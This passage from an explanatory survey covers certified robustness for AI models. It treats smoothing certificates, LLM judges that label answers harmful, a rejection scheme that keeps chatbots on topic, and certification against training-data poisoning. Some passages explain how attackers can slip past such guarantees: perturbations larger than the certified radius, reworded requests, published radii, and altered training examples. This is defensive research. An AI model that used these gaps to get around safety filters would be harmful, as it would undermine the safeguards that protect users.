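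The overlap between two boxes has a convenient scale from 0 to 1, but the same overlap allows a larger error in position for a larger object. At an overlap of 0.8, a box can slide sideways by a ninth of its width, which is about 6 centimetres for a pedestrian half a metre wide and 2 metres for an 18-metre lorry seen from the side. The overlap is also zero for any two boxes that don't touch, however far apart they are.

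Perceptual distances, such as the one Kumar and Goldstein used for generated images, tend to match human judgement better than pixel differences do. But the certificate allows every output within the certified distance. If a neural network computes that distance, some of the allowed images may look quite different to a person even though their features inside the network are similar. The proof is still valid, but it only guarantees similarity as the network measures it.

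### Comparing meanings

Text has no obvious numerical distance, since two answers can mean the same thing without sharing any words. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model as a judge for a model that answers questions about images. The base model answers the same question for many noisy copies of an image, and the judge either labels each answer harmful or harmless, or groups answers with the same meaning. The majority label or group then gets a certificate, as in ordinary classification.

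Because the judge makes mistakes, they correct for its error rate e. If the judge labels a share q of the answers harmless, the formula for the true share is

p = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q = 0.9 and e = 0.05, the true share is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues conclude that the true share is at least q whenever q is above 0.5, even if we know only that e is below 0.5.

That conclusion depends on the judge making both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose the judge labels every harmless answer correctly but also labels 30% of the harmful ones harmless. If 40% of the answers are harmless, the judge labels 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 58% of all answers harmless. The system can then certify "harmless" although most of the answers are harmful. The certificate for the judge's label is still correct, because the model and the judge together are another base model, but it doesn't establish that the label is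 right.

Grouping answers by meaning also conflicts with the shift bound, which requires categories that stay fixed when the input changes. The groups depend on which answers happen to come up among the noisy copies.

*GenOS* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI code generation, requires each certificate to specify which differences between outputs count. A certificate for a finer distinction implies one for a coarser distinction, but not the reverse. For example, a proof that two programs return the same results does not show that they run equally fast.

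### The cost of a failure

The right probability level depends on how much a failure costs. If a failure costs $1,000 and a user can bear an average loss of one cent per run, at most one run in 100,000 may fail, so ε has to be at least 0.99999. The 0.5 common in work on VAEs is far below this. The required level is even higher if an attacker can try repeatedly.

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, do this kind of calculation for a chatbot that should stay on one subject. At ten requests a second, the chatbot handles about 315 million requests a year. If its owner can tolerate one off-topic response a year, the failure probability per request should be about 3 × 10⁻⁹, which they round to 10⁻⁹. (They write ε for this failure probability, which corresponds to 1 − ε here.)

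However, their certificate limits the probability of each forbidden response separately. With 1,000 forbidden responses, the total probability of failure could be 1,000 times as large, so guaranteeing an average of at most one failure a year would require a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹² for each response.

Sampling alone can't practically establish such levels. Even with no failures, it takes about two billion runs to show with 99.9% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁹. The confidence level also has to increase as ε shrinks, because a certified failure rate of one in a million is of little use if the certificate itself has a 1% chance of being false.

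A single pair of r and ε doesn't limit how bad the failures are. A user who can accept frequent small changes but only very rare large ones can require two pairs at once. In the one-dimensional example f(x) = 2x + 0.1η, with independent draws, the margin is 0.16 for r = 0.5 at ε = 0.9, and 0.20 for r = 1 at ε = 0.99999. Both guarantees hold up to 0.16, so adding the second requirement doesn't reduce the margin here.

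### Stable but wrong

A model that estimates every person's age as 40 has an infinite margin at any tolerance, so researchers have to report accuracy alongside robustness. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, ordinary randomised smoothing certified 70.1% of ImageNet pictures at a radius of 0.14, but its certified accuracy was only 56.1%, so one in five certified predictions was wrong.

Zhang and Frank adapt certified accuracy to regression by counting a prediction as correct if it is within 10 degrees of the true rotation. The table gives their results for digits with a certified radius of at least 0.15.

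| Measure | Full method | Without the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and certified, as a share of all digits | 95% | 2% |
| Correct, as a share of certified digits | 100% | 100% |
| Average error on certified digits | 3.9° | 5.8° |

The middle row alone would make the two methods look equally good, although one of them certifies hardly anything.

All three measures use the prediction for the clean input. If that prediction is 10 degrees off and an attack moves it by another 10, the attacked prediction is 20 degrees off, yet the digit still counts as correct and certified. Classifiers don't have this problem, because a certified class doesn't change. For regression, adding the tolerance to the clean error would be more informative. With the full method, this gives an average error under attack of at most 13.9 degrees on these digits, if the certificates are true. A user who needs attacked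 predictions to be within 10 degrees could require a clean error of at most 5 degrees and certify a tolerance of 5.

### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security, because a certificate doesn't show that a prediction is correct or that the input is unaltered. They worry that people who hear "guarantee" will neglect other precautions, which would make certification "security theater".

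They add that certificates can help attackers, because a published radius shows which perturbations are too small to be worth trying. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Attackers also don't have to keep their changes small as measured by the certificate's distance. A Euclidean radius of 0.5 is respectable for an ImageNet classifier, but an attacker can exceed it by changing each of the picture's 150,528 values by less than half a brightness step. A slight rotation can exceed it by far more.

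The paper argues that some protection is not necessarily better than none, because false confidence could cancel out the benefit. This is a claim about how people behave, and the paper presents no measurements of it.

A better reply draws on how *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* describes using a certificate. Suppose an attacker can add perturbations of length up to 0.3. The system computes the certified radius at the image it receives, which may already be altered. If the radius is larger than 0.3, the original image must lie inside the certified region, so the model would have given it the same class. If the radius is smaller, the system returns no prediction.

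This reply works, and it greatly weakens the complaint that certificates can't detect attacks, because the system no longer needs to detect them. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction is safe from an attacker who is known to stay within the certified radius. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can know that an attacker will stay within it. This approach also doesn't correct wrong predictions, and an attacker can still do harm by pushing inputs towards a class boundary, where the system gives no answer.

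The same reasoning applies to continuous outputs. If the input margin at the received input is larger than the attacker's limit, a run on the original input would give an output within r of the current one with probability above ε. When the perturbations are not symmetric, the certificate must cover the reverse of the attacker's changes. For example, if attackers can insert words into a text, it must cover deletions.

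Certifying every input takes a lot of computation, so the paper also proposes a check that uses one noisy run instead of 1,950. It calibrates the check on unlabelled examples so that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs both pass and have a predicted class that an attack has changed. At a radius of 0.14, 56% of ImageNet pictures passed the check. If the same share passed under attack, an attacker could have changed up to 9% of the predictions that passed. The guarantee is an average over inputs, so it doesn't hold for any particular picture or class.

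### Generated text

Few certificates cover freely generated text, and many certificates for language models cover only a label. *CluCERT* (2025) certifies that a text classifier keeps its prediction when an attacker changes up to a given number of words or tokens. Zhou and colleagues tested their certificates for random prompt changes only on classification, with the first generated token as the answer.

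Seferis and colleagues come closer to free text, but they hold the written request fixed and certify only against changes to the accompanying image, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request. They tested LLaVA 1.6, an open model, on harmful requests that it should refuse. Certification with 100 noisy copies took 2.8 seconds and gave an average certified radius about half as large as with 10,000 copies. In the version that labels answers as harmful or harmless, the smoothed system returns only the label.

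The chatbot certificate of Emde and colleagues covers every possible prompt, so it needs no input margin. It works as follows:

1. A large language model proposes a response of N tokens (words or word pieces).
2. A small guide model, trained only on text about the permitted subject, computes its own probability G for that response without seeing the prompt.
3. The system rejects the response if the large model's probability for it is more than 2^(kN) times G, where k is a setting that controls strictness.
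4. After a rejection the system tries again, up to T times in total, and then declines to answer.

The system can return a response only if the large model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) × G. The chance that it does so is therefore at most T × 2^(kN) × G, whatever the prompt. Suppose the guide gives each token of a 20-token off-topic response a probability of 0.01. With k = 4 and one attempt, the limit is 2⁸⁰ × 10⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁶.

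With stricter limits, the system rejects more good answers. On a standard test of medical questions, the score fell from 73.4% without a certificate to 66.7% at a limit of 10⁻⁵ and 47.7% at 10⁻¹⁰. Nobody can list every off-topic response, so Emde and colleagues computed these limits on a finite test collection. Another weakness is that the guide does not use the prompt. "Once a year" is a good answer from a tax chatbot to a question about tax returns, but the system may also accept it as an answer to how often one should shower.

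In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) consider attackers who tamper with the training data instead of the prompt. They distinguish stability, which means that no token of the output changes, from validity, which means an attacker can't produce a particular harmful output. They give the example of cleaning advice, where a different opening word does no harm but a recommendation to mix bleach with ammonia could be dangerous.

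Ghitu and Wicker split the training data among many models, which vote on each token. Altering one training example can change at most one vote. If 100 models cast 60, 30 and 10 votes for three different tokens, an attacker needs to alter at least 15 examples to change the winner, but at least 30 to force a token that had no votes. Validity is therefore easier to certify than stability, and it is often closer to what users need. For outputs of more than 20 tokens, they certified validity against up to nine altered examples in over 90% of cases. The method is slow because many models have to run for every answer, and it doesn't protect against altered prompts.

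### Generated images

There is even less work on image generators. Kumar and Goldstein's certificate for BigGAN covers changes to the generator's latent vector, not changes to a text prompt.

*Cert-LAS* (2026) certifies an ownership watermark in text-to-image models against changes to the model's parameters, but it does not certify the images themselves. According to the paper, certified training is much harder for these models than for the small classifiers that earlier watermark certificates were designed for, because image generators learn continuous distributions with very many dimensions. Neither kind of certificate guarantees that a small change to a written prompt will leave the generated image similar.
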